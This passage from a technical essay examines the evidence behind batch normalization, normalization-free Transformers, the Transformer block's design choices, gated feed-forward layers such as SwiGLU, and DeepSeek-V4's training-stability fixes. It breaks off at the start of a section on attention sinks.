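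The evidence for covariate shift itself was weaker. Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network on handwritten digits and tracked the inputs to one typical neuron. The inputs drifted much less with batch normalization than without it, and the normalized network was more accurate. But this did not show that the reduced drift caused the higher accuracy. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt cited the case in a 2018 critique of speculation presented as explanation.

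### Putting the shift back

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the causal claim in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained three versions of a VGG network, a plain image classifier without residual connections, on CIFAR-10. One had no batch normalization, one had it, and one had it plus random noise added right after every normalization layer. The noise had a nonzero mean, and its distribution changed at every training step, so each layer's inputs kept shifting. If batch normalization works by keeping inputs stable, the noisy version should lose most of the benefit.

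The batch-normalized network with added noise trained nearly as well as the one without it and much better than the unnormalized network, even though its layer inputs were less stable than those of the unnormalized network. The noise was strong enough to matter, since the same amount prevented the unnormalized network from training at all.

A defender could reply that random noise averages out, whereas the drift caused by training does not. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also tried to measure the drift directly. For each layer, they computed the gradient before the earlier layers were updated ($G$) and again after ($G'$), and defined the shift as the size of the difference, $\|G - G'\|$. If updates to the earlier layers do not disturb a layer, the two gradients are the same.

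By this measure, batch normalization left the shift about the same or increased it. The clearest case was a 25-layer network with no activation functions, trained on all its data at once to exclude other sources of variation. This network had almost no shift until batch normalization was added, which made the two gradients nearly unrelated but also made the network train far better. A network that learns faster also changes more at each step, which may account for part of the increase, but the result is still very hard to reconcile with the idea that batch normalization helps by reducing the shift.

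*Machine Learning* (2025) and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still give the old explanation without mentioning the refutation. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) favors the alternative from Santurkar and colleagues but calls the two explanations complementary, even though the noise experiment is evidence against the older one.

### A smoother loss surface

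They proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss surface smoother, so that the gradient at one point stays similar to the gradient some distance away. At various points in training, they moved along the gradient and measured how much it changed. It changed far less with batch normalization, by a factor of nearly 100 early in training. This would explain why batch normalization makes higher learning rates safe.

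They also proved a theorem. It compares two networks that are identical except that one has a single batch normalization layer after one fully connected layer, at one moment in training, with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ held constant. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to one neuron's outputs over a batch of $m$ examples, $\hat g$ the same gradient in the normalized network, and $\hat y$ the normalized outputs. Then

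$$\|\hat g\|^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\|g\|^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle \mathbf{1}, g\rangle^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle g, \hat y\rangle^2\right)$$

The two subtracted terms remove the gradient's components in two directions, which correspond to adding the same amount to all of a neuron's outputs and multiplying them all by the same positive number. Neither change affects the normalized outputs. In the VGG experiments a batch had 128 examples, so the gradient has 128 dimensions per neuron. If it pointed in a random direction, losing two of them would remove less than 2% of its squared length. Santurkar and colleagues argue that the reduction is bigger because real gradients lie largely in these two directions. The factor $\gamma^2/\sigma^2$ can lower the bound further, but it can also raise it when the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a neuron's outputs is less than $\gamma$. Santurkar and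 colleagues report that $\sigma$ tends to be large in practice.

Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018) objected in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* that a smoother surface speeds up gradient descent by a constant factor at best. They added that the analysis considers only one direction on the surface at a time and freezes parameters that real networks learn.

The experimental evidence for the smoothness explanation also has a gap. Santurkar and colleagues tried other ways of normalizing, such as dividing by the average absolute value. These made the input distributions even less stable than in an unnormalized network, but they smoothed the loss surface and trained about as well as batch normalization. This is good evidence against the covariate shift explanation but weaker evidence for smoothness, because all the networks with smoother surfaces were also normalized.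 The evidence doesn't include an equivalent of the noise experiment for smoothness, which would involve keeping the normalization, roughening the loss surface and checking whether the benefit disappears.

### Exploding gradients

In a 2019 paper, however, Greg Yang and colleagues calculated that batch normalization itself makes gradients explode at the start of training in deep networks without residual connections.

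The arithmetic is short for a wide ReLU network with large batches. Normalized inputs have variance 1. ReLU replaces the negative half with zeros, which leaves outputs with a variance of $(\pi-1)/2\pi$, or about 0.34. The next normalization layer scales them back up to 1, and the gradient on its way back undergoes the same amplification. ReLU also blocks the gradient wherever the input was negative, which halves its squared size. Each layer therefore multiplies the squared gradient by

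$$\frac{1/2}{(\pi-1)/2\pi} = \frac{\pi}{\pi-1} \approx 1.47$$

Over 50 layers, the gradient grows about 14,000-fold. This shows that the smoothness theorem's conclusion can't simply be repeated layer after layer. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers adding one layer to an otherwise unchanged network. At sixteen layers, a typical depth for VGG, the growth is only about twentyfold, so the networks that Santurkar and colleagues measured were too shallow to show much of the problem. The calculation applies only before training, and the explosion may fade once training begins, since Kaiming He and colleagues reported gradients of reasonable size in their plain networks.

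Residual connections prevent gradients from growing exponentially with depth. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, notes that in residual networks with layer normalization at the start of each block, gradients grow only as a power of the depth, whatever the starting weights.

Soham De and Samuel Smith explained in 2020 that normalization in this combination makes the blocks start out close to the identity, so the network behaves at first like a much shallower one. Without normalization, each block's correction starts out about as large as its input, so the variance of the running sum doubles with every block. Normalization gives each correction a variance of about 1 instead. After 100 blocks the sum has a variance of about 100, and the next correction adds only 1%.

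De and Smith also tested this explanation by removing the normalization and keeping the suspected cause. Their method, SkipInit, multiplies each correction by a learned number that starts at zero. With it, very deep residual networks trained without normalization. They also found that the higher learning rates batch normalization allows helped mainly with large batches, which limits how much of the method's success the smoothness account can explain.

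### Length and direction

Kohler and colleagues started from the fact that the length of a neuron's weight vector has no effect after normalization. Batch normalization splits the weights into a direction $w$ and a separate learned length $g$:

$$\tilde w = g\,\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^{T} S w}}$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. For one neuron that separates two classes, with inputs from a Gaussian distribution, they proved that all the points where the gradient vanishes lie along the same line. A method that searches for the direction separately can exploit this. The remaining error then shrinks by a constant factor at every step, whereas the known guarantee for ordinary gradient descent on this problem is much slower. The proof also needs a special rule for step sizes, and for the simplest problem they studied, fitting a straight line, batch normalization gave no better rate than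 ordinary gradient descent.

Weight normalization, an earlier method, also separates the length of the weights from their direction, but it uses no batch statistics. In 2017, Igor Gitman and Boris Ginsburg compared it with batch normalization by training a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. Weight normalization reached higher accuracy on the training images, but its accuracy on new images was about six percentage points lower. Separating length from direction may therefore explain fast training, but not why batch-normalized networks do well on new data. Ioffe and Szegedy suggested in 2015 that they do well because each example's output depends on the other, randomly chosen examples in its batch, which makes it harder for the network to memorize individual examples.

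### One question or several

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different effects of batch normalization. De and Smith explain how networks can be very deep. Smoothness and the scaling derivation concern how large a step can be. Kohler and colleagues explain fast convergence in a simplified problem, and the randomness of batches relates to performance on new data. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) adds that subtracting the mean stops weights from drifting steadily negative, an effect nobody intended.

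If batch normalization does several jobs, replacing it should require several substitutes. In 2021, Andrew Brock and colleagues replaced it in residual image classifiers that performed very well. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes their recipe as a combination of special initialization, normalized weights, a limit on the size of gradients, and heavy regularization (measures against memorizing the training data). Internal covariate shift offered a single explanation for everything batch normalization did, which probably helped the idea spread.

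### Imitating a trained layer

Transformers normalize each token separately, so explanations that depend on batches don't apply to them. Zhu and colleagues plotted the inputs of layer normalization against its outputs in trained Transformers to see what it did.

For any single token the plot is a straight line, since normalization subtracts one number and divides by another. Tokens with more extreme values have larger standard deviations, however, and therefore flatter lines. Together the lines form an S. About 99% of the points lie in the nearly straight middle, and the extreme values are squashed at the ends. The shape resembles tanh, a function that rises from −1 to 1, so Zhu and colleagues replaced every normalization layer with

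$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

They named it Dynamic Tanh, or DyT. It transforms each number separately, without computing a mean or variance. Each layer has a single learned scale, $\alpha$.

They hypothesized that normalization matters because it squashes extreme values. This explanation was post hoc, but it implied a testable prediction that squashing alone should be enough. In a vision Transformer on ImageNet, DyT reached 82.5% accuracy, against 82.3% for layer normalization. When they kept $\alpha$ and removed the tanh, training collapsed. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) later tried a function that clips values to between −1 and 1, with a learned scale and shift, and it also reached 82.3%.

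Chen and colleagues then searched for a better function. They found that a good replacement has outputs that are bounded and balanced around zero, responds to small inputs, and either always rises or always falls. The best of many candidates was erf, another S-shaped function, which scored 82.8%. Their version, Derf, also beat layer normalization on image generation, speech and DNA tasks. They had chosen erf using the image tasks, so the speech and DNA results are more convincing.

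Similarity to normalization does not explain these gains. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives a function from layer normalization that matches its treatment of extreme values more closely than tanh does. The search included a function from that family, and it scored 82.3%, the same as layer normalization and lower than tanh or erf. The better replacements seem to help by limiting what the network can memorize, since DyT and Derf had a higher training loss than normalization in every model that Chen and colleagues checked.

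### Whether normalization was needed

If that is right, the advantage should disappear in language models, which are usually trained on each piece of text only once or a few times and so have little chance to memorize it. Derf did no better than layer normalization on a small GPT-2 model, and DyT was slightly worse. Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, also found DyT slightly worse. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, varied the amount of text. In the table, the figures for Zhu and colleagues are training losses and the rest are losses on held-out text, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

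| Experiment | Model size | Training tokens per parameter | Loss with normalization | Loss with DyT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 7 billion | 29 | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 70 billion | 3 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Byun and colleagues | 374 million | 20 | 3.22 | 3.30 |
| Byun and colleagues | 1 billion | 20 | 2.88 | 2.89 |
| Verma | 64 million | 0.02 | 9.38 | 6.82 |
| Verma | 64 million | 1.8 | 3.63 | 4.31 |

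DyT did much better than the normalized model when there was very little text, which the normalized model memorized, but much worse when there was more. On the larger dataset, Verma found that a normalized model with dropout, a standard method that switches off random neurons to reduce memorization, had about the same loss as DyT. This supports the idea that squashing limits what a network can learn. The size of DyT's disadvantage is less certain. The 70-billion-parameter model had only slightly more text per parameter and showed no disadvantage. Verma's runs were also short, and raising $\alpha$ steadily reduced the disadvantage, so tuning probably explains some of it.

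Tuning matters more without normalization. For the large language models, Zhu and colleagues had to search for starting values of $\alpha$, which fell from 0.8 in the attention layers of the smallest model to 0.2 in the largest, and they had to add a learned multiplier at the input. Alekseev later offered a theoretical reason for this sensitivity, which is that gradients grow faster with depth under tanh-like functions than under layer normalization, and a smaller $\alpha$ slows the growth. Verma's DyT models failed to train in two of six runs with a design similar to Meta's Llama models.

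A Transformer therefore doesn't need to compute means and variances, but it does need some way to control the size of its signals. During training, $\alpha$ closely followed one divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, so DyT gradually learned to approximate what normalization calculates immediately. Byun and colleagues restored part of this calculation by measuring the variance once per block and using it to set the input to tanh. Their 1-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.80, lower than either option in the table.

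None of this transfers directly to batch normalization. When Zhu and colleagues put DyT into a 50-layer residual image classifier, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.9%. They suspect this is because such networks normalize once for every layer of weights, while a Transformer normalizes once for several. One way to test this would be to train the same classifier with fewer normalization layers and then replace those with DyT.

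## The Transformer block: what was derived, what was tested and what was left unexplained

Residual connections and normalization already existed when Vaswani and colleagues built the Transformer around them. They proposed dropping recurrence and letting attention alone carry information between words. They calculated some details of the block, compared alternatives for others and gave no reason for the rest. Designers have since changed most of those details. The best-known change, a gated feed-forward layer, came from a paper that did not explain it.

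### Counting steps

The argument for attention rests on counting. Let $n$ be the number of tokens and $d$ the number of entries in each token's vector. Leaving out constant factors, the counts for one layer are:

| Layer | Arithmetic | Steps in sequence | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | $n^2 d$ | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | $n d^2$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| Convolution over $k$ neighboring tokens | $k n d^2$ | 1 | $\log_k n$, over several layers |

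For a sentence of 50 tokens, each represented by 512 numbers, attention needs about 1.3 million multiplications and a recurrent layer needs about 13 million. The recurrent layer must also take its 50 steps in order, while a graphics chip can do nearly all of the attention arithmetic at once.

The prediction about computation was correct. The base Transformer trained in 12 hours on eight chips and scored 27.3 BLEU on English-to-German translation. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. The best earlier system, an ensemble of convolutional networks, scored 26.4 and took about 23 times as much arithmetic to train.

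Vaswani and colleagues did not separately test the claim that shorter paths make distant relationships easier to learn. The Transformer differed from competing models in many ways, so its higher score can't be credited to path length in particular. Their paper does describe a suitable experiment, in which each token attends only to its $r$ nearest neighbors. This lengthens the longest path to about $n/r$ and leaves the rest of the design unchanged. They proposed this restriction to save computation on long texts and left it for future work.

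The argument that attention needs less arithmetic than recurrence also depends on the length of the text. It holds only while the number of tokens $n$ is smaller than the vector size $d$, as it was for sentences in 2017. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model accepts a million tokens and has vectors of 7,168 numbers, so by the same formulas full attention would need about 140 times as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer. DeepSeek therefore does not connect every pair of tokens directly. Some layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry and select 1,024 of these entries for each token. Others merge every 128 tokens and use all the entries. Each token also attends individually to the 128 most recent tokens.

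### Choices inside the block

The variance argument for the divisor $\sqrt{d_k}$ extends to the gradients. For queries of length 64, the divisor reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 8 to 1. Suppose a token attends to two others. If their scores differ by 8, softmax gives the higher one a weight $p$ of 0.9997, and the sensitivity of that weight to the score, $p(1-p)$, is about 0.0003. If the scores differ by 1, $p$ is 0.73 and the sensitivity is 0.20, nearly 600 times as large. This arithmetic supports the suspicion that large scores make gradients vanish in an untrained network. But the 2017 paper reports no run without the divisor, so it doesn't establish whether this is why unscaled attention did worse.

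The calculation treats queries and keys as independent, but training makes them dependent because the model learns which queries should match which keys. DeepSeek-V4 therefore adds a further safeguard by normalizing every query and key just before computing the scores. Apart from a learned rescaling, a normalized vector of 512 entries has length $\sqrt{512}$, so no dot product can exceed 512, and the 2017 divisor would reduce that limit to about 23. A later theory of very wide networks led to a different divisor.

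An informal argument supported using multiple heads. One head produces a single weighted average, which blurs the tokens it attends to, whereas several heads can keep different averages apart. This implies that one head should do worse than several, but it doesn't determine how many to use. Vaswani and colleagues tried five values, keeping the total arithmetic constant. One head scored 24.9 BLEU, four scored 25.5, eight and sixteen both scored 25.8, and thirty-two scored 25.4. They concluded that quality drops with too many heads, but shorter queries may explain the drop. Keeping the arithmetic constant meant shortening the queries as heads were added, and with 32 heads each query had only 16 numbers. Eight heads with queries that short scored 25.1.

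Halving the width of the feed-forward layer lowered the score from 25.8 to 25.4, and doubling it raised the score to 26.2. Expanding each vector fourfold was therefore a compromise between quality and size.

The comparison of positional encodings was the least conclusive, with 25.8 for the fixed waves and 25.7 for learned encodings. The hypothesis was that the waves would make relative positions easy to learn. For any one frequency, the sine and cosine of a position are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Moving $k$ positions along the sentence turns the point through the same angle wherever it starts, and a linear function can perform that turn. Most current models use neither encoding but keep the geometry. In rotary position embedding, which DeepSeek-V4 uses, the model turns parts of the queries and keys through angles proportional to their positions. The dot product of two vectors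 turned this way depends on the difference between their angles, so relative position enters the score directly. The property behind the 2017 hypothesis proved useful, but the experiment gave no evidence that the original model used it.

"Attention Is All You Need" reports 18 variations of the base model. A footnote credits co-author Niki Parmar with evaluating "countless model variants," so most of the search that led to the design was not reported.

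By 2026, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model differed from the original in every row of this comparison:

| 2017 design | Support given in 2017 | Larger DeepSeek-V4 model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between all tokens | Counts of steps and path lengths | Attention to merged groups and to the last 128 tokens |
| 8 heads, each with its own keys and values | Informal argument, five values compared | 128 heads sharing one set of vectors as both keys and values |
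| Sine and cosine waves added to the input | Hypothesis, near tie with learned encodings | Rotation of queries and keys |
| Layer normalization | None | RMS normalization, which does not subtract the mean |
| ReLU feed-forward layer | Three widths compared | Gated layers divided among 384 experts |
| Plain residual connection | Earlier work on images | Four streams with constrained mixing |

The overall plan remains. Attention alternates with feed-forward layers, softmax turns dot products into weights, several heads work in parallel, and every layer adds to a running sum. Much of the change in the attention layers was meant to save memory, because a model generating text has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens its design needs about 2% of the storage of a common alternative.

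### A gate without a reason

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, changed the feed-forward layer. Noam Shazeer was one of the Transformer's designers. Without biases, the original layer is

$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\mathrm{ReLU}}(x) = \max(xW_1,\,0)\,W_2$$

The gated version multiplies the input by two matrices instead of one, applies an activation function to one of the results and multiplies the two together, entry by entry:

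$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\mathrm{SwiGLU}}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW)\otimes xV\big)\,W_2$$

Here $\mathrm{Swish}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. An automated search had found this function a few years earlier. The first branch, $\mathrm{Swish}(xW)$, scales the second, $xV$, entry by entry. If an entry of $xW$ is 2 and the matching entry of $xV$ is 3, Swish turns the 2 into 1.76 and the product is 5.3. If the entry of $xW$ is −2 instead, Swish gives −0.24 and the product is −0.7.

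GLU stands for gated linear unit. Yann Dauphin and colleagues had introduced the original GLU for convolutional language models. It used a sigmoid instead of Swish, so its gate lies between 0 and 1. Shazeer also tried ReLU (ReGLU), no function (bilinear), and GELU (GEGLU). GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$.

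A third matrix adds weights to the layer, which could improve the results by itself. Shazeer therefore cut the number of hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048. With vectors of 768 numbers, the original layer has $2 \times 768 \times 3072$ weights and the gated one has $3 \times 768 \times 2048$, both equal to 4,718,592.

He trained a model with each kind of layer to fill in missing stretches of web text and measured the log-perplexity, the average loss per token, on text held out from training. It was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU. The difference of 0.041 between ReLU and SwiGLU means a perplexity about 4% lower, with no more parameters or arithmetic. GELU and Swish without a gate were no better than ReLU, at 1.679 and 1.683. After fine-tuning on language tasks, the gated layers usually beat the ungated ones, but the ranking among them was mostly noise. ReGLU had the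 best average on one group of tasks and SwiGLU on another.

In the paper, Shazeer gives no reason for the improvement and jokingly attributes it, "as all else, to divine benevolence." There was also no argument beforehand that these layers should be better.

### Testing many changes at once

A year later, Shazeer joined a larger group that tested more than 40 proposed changes to the Transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021). To find out why widely used models had adopted so few of these changes, they put them all into one codebase and kept the training settings fixed. Their baseline already differed from the 2017 design in two ways. It used relative positions, and it normalized before each layer instead of after, a change that they say every current implementation had adopted because it made training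 more effective.

Only 15 of the 51 Transformer variants in the main table ended with a lower loss than the baseline, some by very little, and five of the 15 were the gated feed-forward layers. The successful changes were mostly small, such as a new activation function, or made the model larger or slower, or were first developed in the same codebase. Methods that performed well in their original papers often did worse than the unmodified Transformer.

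To check whether coding mistakes explained the results, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 methods to review the code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. They also tested whether the new methods needed different training settings by trying 25 configurations of one method, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. Its loss after 65,536 steps fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182. They concluded that improvements to the Transformer often fail to carry over from one implementation and task to another.

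One case study can't rule out that poor settings held back the other methods, and settings chosen for ordinary Transformers probably favored the baseline. But a change that helps only after a separate search for settings is less useful to designers, which was partly the researchers' point. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tested a different set of changes in models of one to three billion parameters and reached the same conclusion. It also found that lower training loss can be a poor guide to performance on tasks, especially for recent changes to the outputs of attention.

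The gated layers did well in both studies from Shazeer's group at Google. The figures are final losses on held-out text. The two columns have different baselines, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Layer | Function on the gate | Shazeer | Narang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No gate | 1.677 | 1.838 |
| GLU | Sigmoid | 1.663 | 1.814 |
| Bilinear | None | 1.648 | 1.798 |
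| ReGLU | ReLU | 1.645 | 1.803 |
| SwiGLU | Swish | 1.636 | 1.789 |
| GEGLU | GELU | 1.633 | 1.792 |

The bilinear layer has no activation function, yet it achieves 70% to 80% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU. Most of the benefit therefore comes from multiplying two learned projections of the same input. The sigmoid version helps least, even though it fits the usual picture of a gate that opens and closes.

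The table also gives no reason to prefer SwiGLU to GEGLU. Each beat the other once, by 0.003, and results for a single design typically varied by more than that in Shazeer's shorter runs. Designers still settled on SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted gated layer in language models, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples.

### A kernel theory of gating

Six years after the joke about divine benevolence, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argued in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* that gated networks learn faster because the gate makes training examples interfere less with one another.

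Their tool is the neural tangent kernel, a table with one row and one column for each training example. The entry for examples $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of two gradients of the network's output $f$ with respect to all its parameters:

$$K_{ij} = \big\langle \nabla_\theta f(x_i),\, \nabla_\theta f(x_j) \big\rangle$$

A large entry in the table means that a training step on one example also changes the output for the other. In extremely wide networks, each weight moves so little during training that the table stays almost constant. In this kernel regime, the course of training can be calculated exactly for a squared loss. The errors on the examples split into independent components, one for each eigenvector of the table, and each training step multiplies a component by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

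The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, since too large a step makes the corresponding component grow. The smallest eigenvalue then determines how long the slowest component takes to shrink. The ratio of the largest to the smallest is the condition number $\kappa$. With a learning rate of one divided by the largest eigenvalue and $\kappa = 100$, the slowest component shrinks by 1% per step and needs about 230 steps to fall tenfold. If $\kappa = 10$, it needs about 22.

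Lyu and colleagues compare two-layer networks with and without a gate. If $d$ is the number of inputs, adding the gate changes the table to approximately

$$\tilde K_{ij} \approx K_{ij}\,\frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{d}$$

They assume that the inputs are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The new factor is then close to 1 for an example paired with itself. For two different examples, it is a random positive or negative number of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.1 when $d = 100$. The gate therefore leaves the diagonal of the table almost unchanged and shrinks the other entries.

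This matters because ReLU never produces negative outputs, so every pair of examples has some positive overlap. The component in which all the outputs rise or fall together therefore has a very large eigenvalue, which forces a small learning rate. The random signs of the new factor break up this component without lowering the smallest eigenvalue.

For $n$ training examples, the theorem in the main text gives a condition number of order $n/d$ without the gate and $n/d^2$ with it. The detailed calculations in the appendix give $n$ and $n/d$ instead, so the main text seems to be missing a factor of $d$. Either way, the gate reduces the condition number by a factor of about $d$. With 10,000 examples, 100 inputs and a very wide network, the appendix's formulas give condition numbers of roughly 17,500 without the gate and 280 with it.

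This is compatible with the shattered gradients account of residual connections, even though in that account training suffers because gradients at different inputs have too little in common. Shattering harms training when nearly identical inputs have unrelated gradients, but the gate's factor is close to 1 when inputs are nearly identical.

The theory also implies that the ungated network learns faster at first, because its largest component shrinks quickly, and that the gated one overtakes it later. Lyu and colleagues observed this in two-layer networks trained on artificial data and handwritten digits, including networks with GELU and Swish. A higher learning rate made the early lead smaller, as the theory predicts. Gated layers also lowered the condition number in both an image Transformer and GPT-2. Gated and ungated models with the same training loss had about the same loss on new data,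 which fits the claim that gating mainly speeds up training.

The theorem assumes two layers, nearly motionless weights, Gaussian inputs, and more examples than input dimensions, conditions far from those in a language model. Real token vectors often share common directions, so $x_i \cdot x_j/d$ may not be close to zero for different tokens, and the gate would then separate them less. The measurements on GPT-2 suggest that part of the effect remains, but they do not show that the lower condition number is why the model trains better. A direct test would lower the condition number of an ungated network by some other means and check whether it then trains as well as the gated one.

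### Whether the theorem would have chosen SwiGLU

The proof compares only ReLU with ReGLU. The helpful factor comes from the linear branch $xV$, which all the gated layers share, so the theorem gives a reason to add a gate but not to choose Swish as its activation function. Someone who had proved it in 2019 would still have needed Shazeer's experiments to choose among the gated layers.

The theory has more trouble explaining the bilinear layer. Without an activation function, the output of the two-layer network is a quadratic function of its input, and so is every entry of its gradient. With 100 inputs, there are only 5,050 independent quadratic terms, so given more than 5,050 examples, some eigenvalues are exactly zero and the condition number is infinite. By this measure, the bilinear layer should be much worse than ReGLU, but ReGLU was better by only 0.003 in one of the two experiments,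 and the bilinear layer was better by 0.005 in the other. A deep Transformer may avoid the problem because it has other sources of nonlinearity. If so, the condition number of a two-layer network is a poor guide to choosing among gated layers.

*Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) offers a rival explanation based on what the layers can represent. A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces. Multiplying by a second linear branch, as a gated layer does, makes the pieces quadratic. In standard approximation theory, halving the width of each piece divides the error by about four for linear pieces and by about eight for quadratic ones, so the error of a gated network should fall faster as the network grows. The derivation is for functions of one variable, and the paper reports experiments that match the predicted rates.

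If gating only speeds up learning, an ungated model of the same size should eventually catch up with a gated one, but if gating improves what the model can represent, a gap should remain and widen as models grow. In Shazeer's experiment, SwiGLU's lead over ReLU shrank from 0.053 to 0.041 as the number of training steps rose eightfold. Narang and colleagues saw it fall from 0.055 to 0.049. Most of the lead survived, which fits the second theory somewhat better, but the ungated model might still catch up with more training.

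### Removing the open tail

Swish differs from the original sigmoid in that it has no upper limit. For large positive inputs it grows in proportion to the input, a feature known as the open positive tail. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, replaced Swish with a gate that rises to a peak and then falls back to zero:

$$\phi(g) = c_0 \tanh(g)\,\mathrm{sech}(g)$$

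where $\mathrm{sech}(g)$ is one divided by the hyperbolic cosine of $g$. They took the shape from the equations of a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, and named the result MemGLU. With $c_0 = 1$, the gate peaks at 0.5 when $g$ is about 0.88. At $g = 3$ it is down to 0.1, whereas Swish has risen to 2.9.

Ge and colleagues trained language models with 9 million and 30 million parameters, three times for each gate. Each pair of runs had the same starting weights and the same order of data, and they chose $c_0$ to make the two gates' outputs equally large at the start. MemGLU's loss was 0.111% lower in the smaller models and 0.122% higher in the larger ones. For comparison, SwiGLU's advantage over ReLU in Shazeer's experiment was about 2.4%. Setting $c_0$ to 1 in the small models, which made the gate's outputs larger, increased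 MemGLU's lead to 0.523%, so the scale of the gate mattered more there than its tail.

They then removed the tail from trained SwiGLU models, with a very different result. Holding the gate constant beyond 0.88 raised the loss of the 30-million-parameter models by 0.12, and setting it to zero there raised the loss by 0.96. The trained models relied heavily on the tail. Only about 5% of the gate inputs lay beyond 0.88, but they produced about half of the gates' total squared output. In MemGLU, the same region produced 8%.

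As with DETR's encoder, a trained network can depend on a part that it would not have needed if trained without it. Anyone who studied only trained SwiGLU models would probably have concluded that the open tail was essential. The experiment counts against any explanation that requires a gate without an upper limit, at least in small models. Both theories of gating are fairly easy to reconcile with the result, because MemGLU keeps the linear branch and is itself nearly linear around zero. The models are tiny by current standards, though, and MemGLU won in all three of the smaller pairs but lost in all three of the larger ones, so its disadvantage might grow with size.

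### Two fixes for unstable training

SwiGLU can cause problems in very large models because it multiplies two numbers that can both grow without limit. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that SwiGLU sometimes needs clamping, a hard limit on its values, and mentions PowLU, an alternative function that keeps the values under control.

The feed-forward layers in DeepSeek's V4 models are mixtures of experts, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many separate feed-forward networks. The larger model uses 6 of 384 experts for each token, plus one that all tokens share. The loss repeatedly jumped during training. Going back to an earlier saved state helped for a while, but the jumps returned. DeepSeek found that the jumps always coincided with extreme values in the expert layers and that routing seemed to make these values worse.

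It adopted two fixes. The first, anticipatory routing, breaks the link between the router and the rest of the network. At step $t$, the model processes the data with its current parameters $\theta_t$ but chooses the experts with older parameters, $\theta_{t-\Delta t}$. To avoid loading two sets of parameters, the system fetches each batch early, computes the choice of experts and stores that choice until the model processes the batch. Anticipatory routing adds about 20% to the training time while it runs, so the system switches it on only after the loss jumps and switches it off again later.

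The other fix was to clamp SwiGLU. DeepSeek limited the linear branch to between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10, so no product can exceed 100 in size. The gate needs no lower limit because Swish never falls below about −0.28. DeepSeek reports that clamping eliminated the extreme values and that neither fix hurt the model's performance.

DeepSeek had traced the jumps to extreme values and suspected a feedback loop in the routing, so it used clamping to target the extreme values and anticipatory routing to target the loop. But it says that the underlying mechanism of both fixes remains "an open question." Clamping may work because it limits the products, but a limit of 100 would also weaken any feedback through the router, so the two suspected causes are hard to separate. Training one model with clamping alone and another with anticipatory routing alone, both from a state saved shortly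 before a jump, would show whether either fix is enough.

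## Attention sinks: a role discovered only in trained models

People chose every part of the Transformer block, including parts that nobody could justify, but training also produces regular structures that nobody designed. One is the attention sink, a token, usually the first, that receives much of the attention weight although it carries little information. Researchers noticed sinks in 2023 while trying to save memory. They can now describe what sinks do and remove them, but they still disagree about why training creates them.

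### Four tokens the model could not lose

In long conversations, the keys and values that a language model stores take up a lot of memory. An obvious way to save memory is to keep only those of the most recent tokens, but Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that predictions become far worse as soon as the first tokens are dropped. When Llama-2-13B processed a book with only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, its perplexity was 5,158. With the first 4 tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40.

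The opening words of a book have little bearing on a sentence tens of thousands of tokens later. To check that their meaning was irrelevant, Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, and perplexity stayed low, at 5.60. Deleting the tokens had hurt the model because, beyond the first two layers of Llama-2-7B, the heads put much of their attention weight on the first token. If that token holds 90% of a head's weight, deleting it multiplies every other weight by ten, which never happened in training.

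In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B had one, and 91% still did when the input was random tokens. In a small model they trained, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run.

### Weights that must sum to one

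Xiao and colleagues attributed attention sinks to softmax. Its weights always sum to 1, so a head must assign weight to some tokens even when none are relevant. Suppose a head is processing the third token of "The cat sat," and the values of the three tokens are the single numbers 0, 6 and 3.

| Situation | Scores | Weights | Output |
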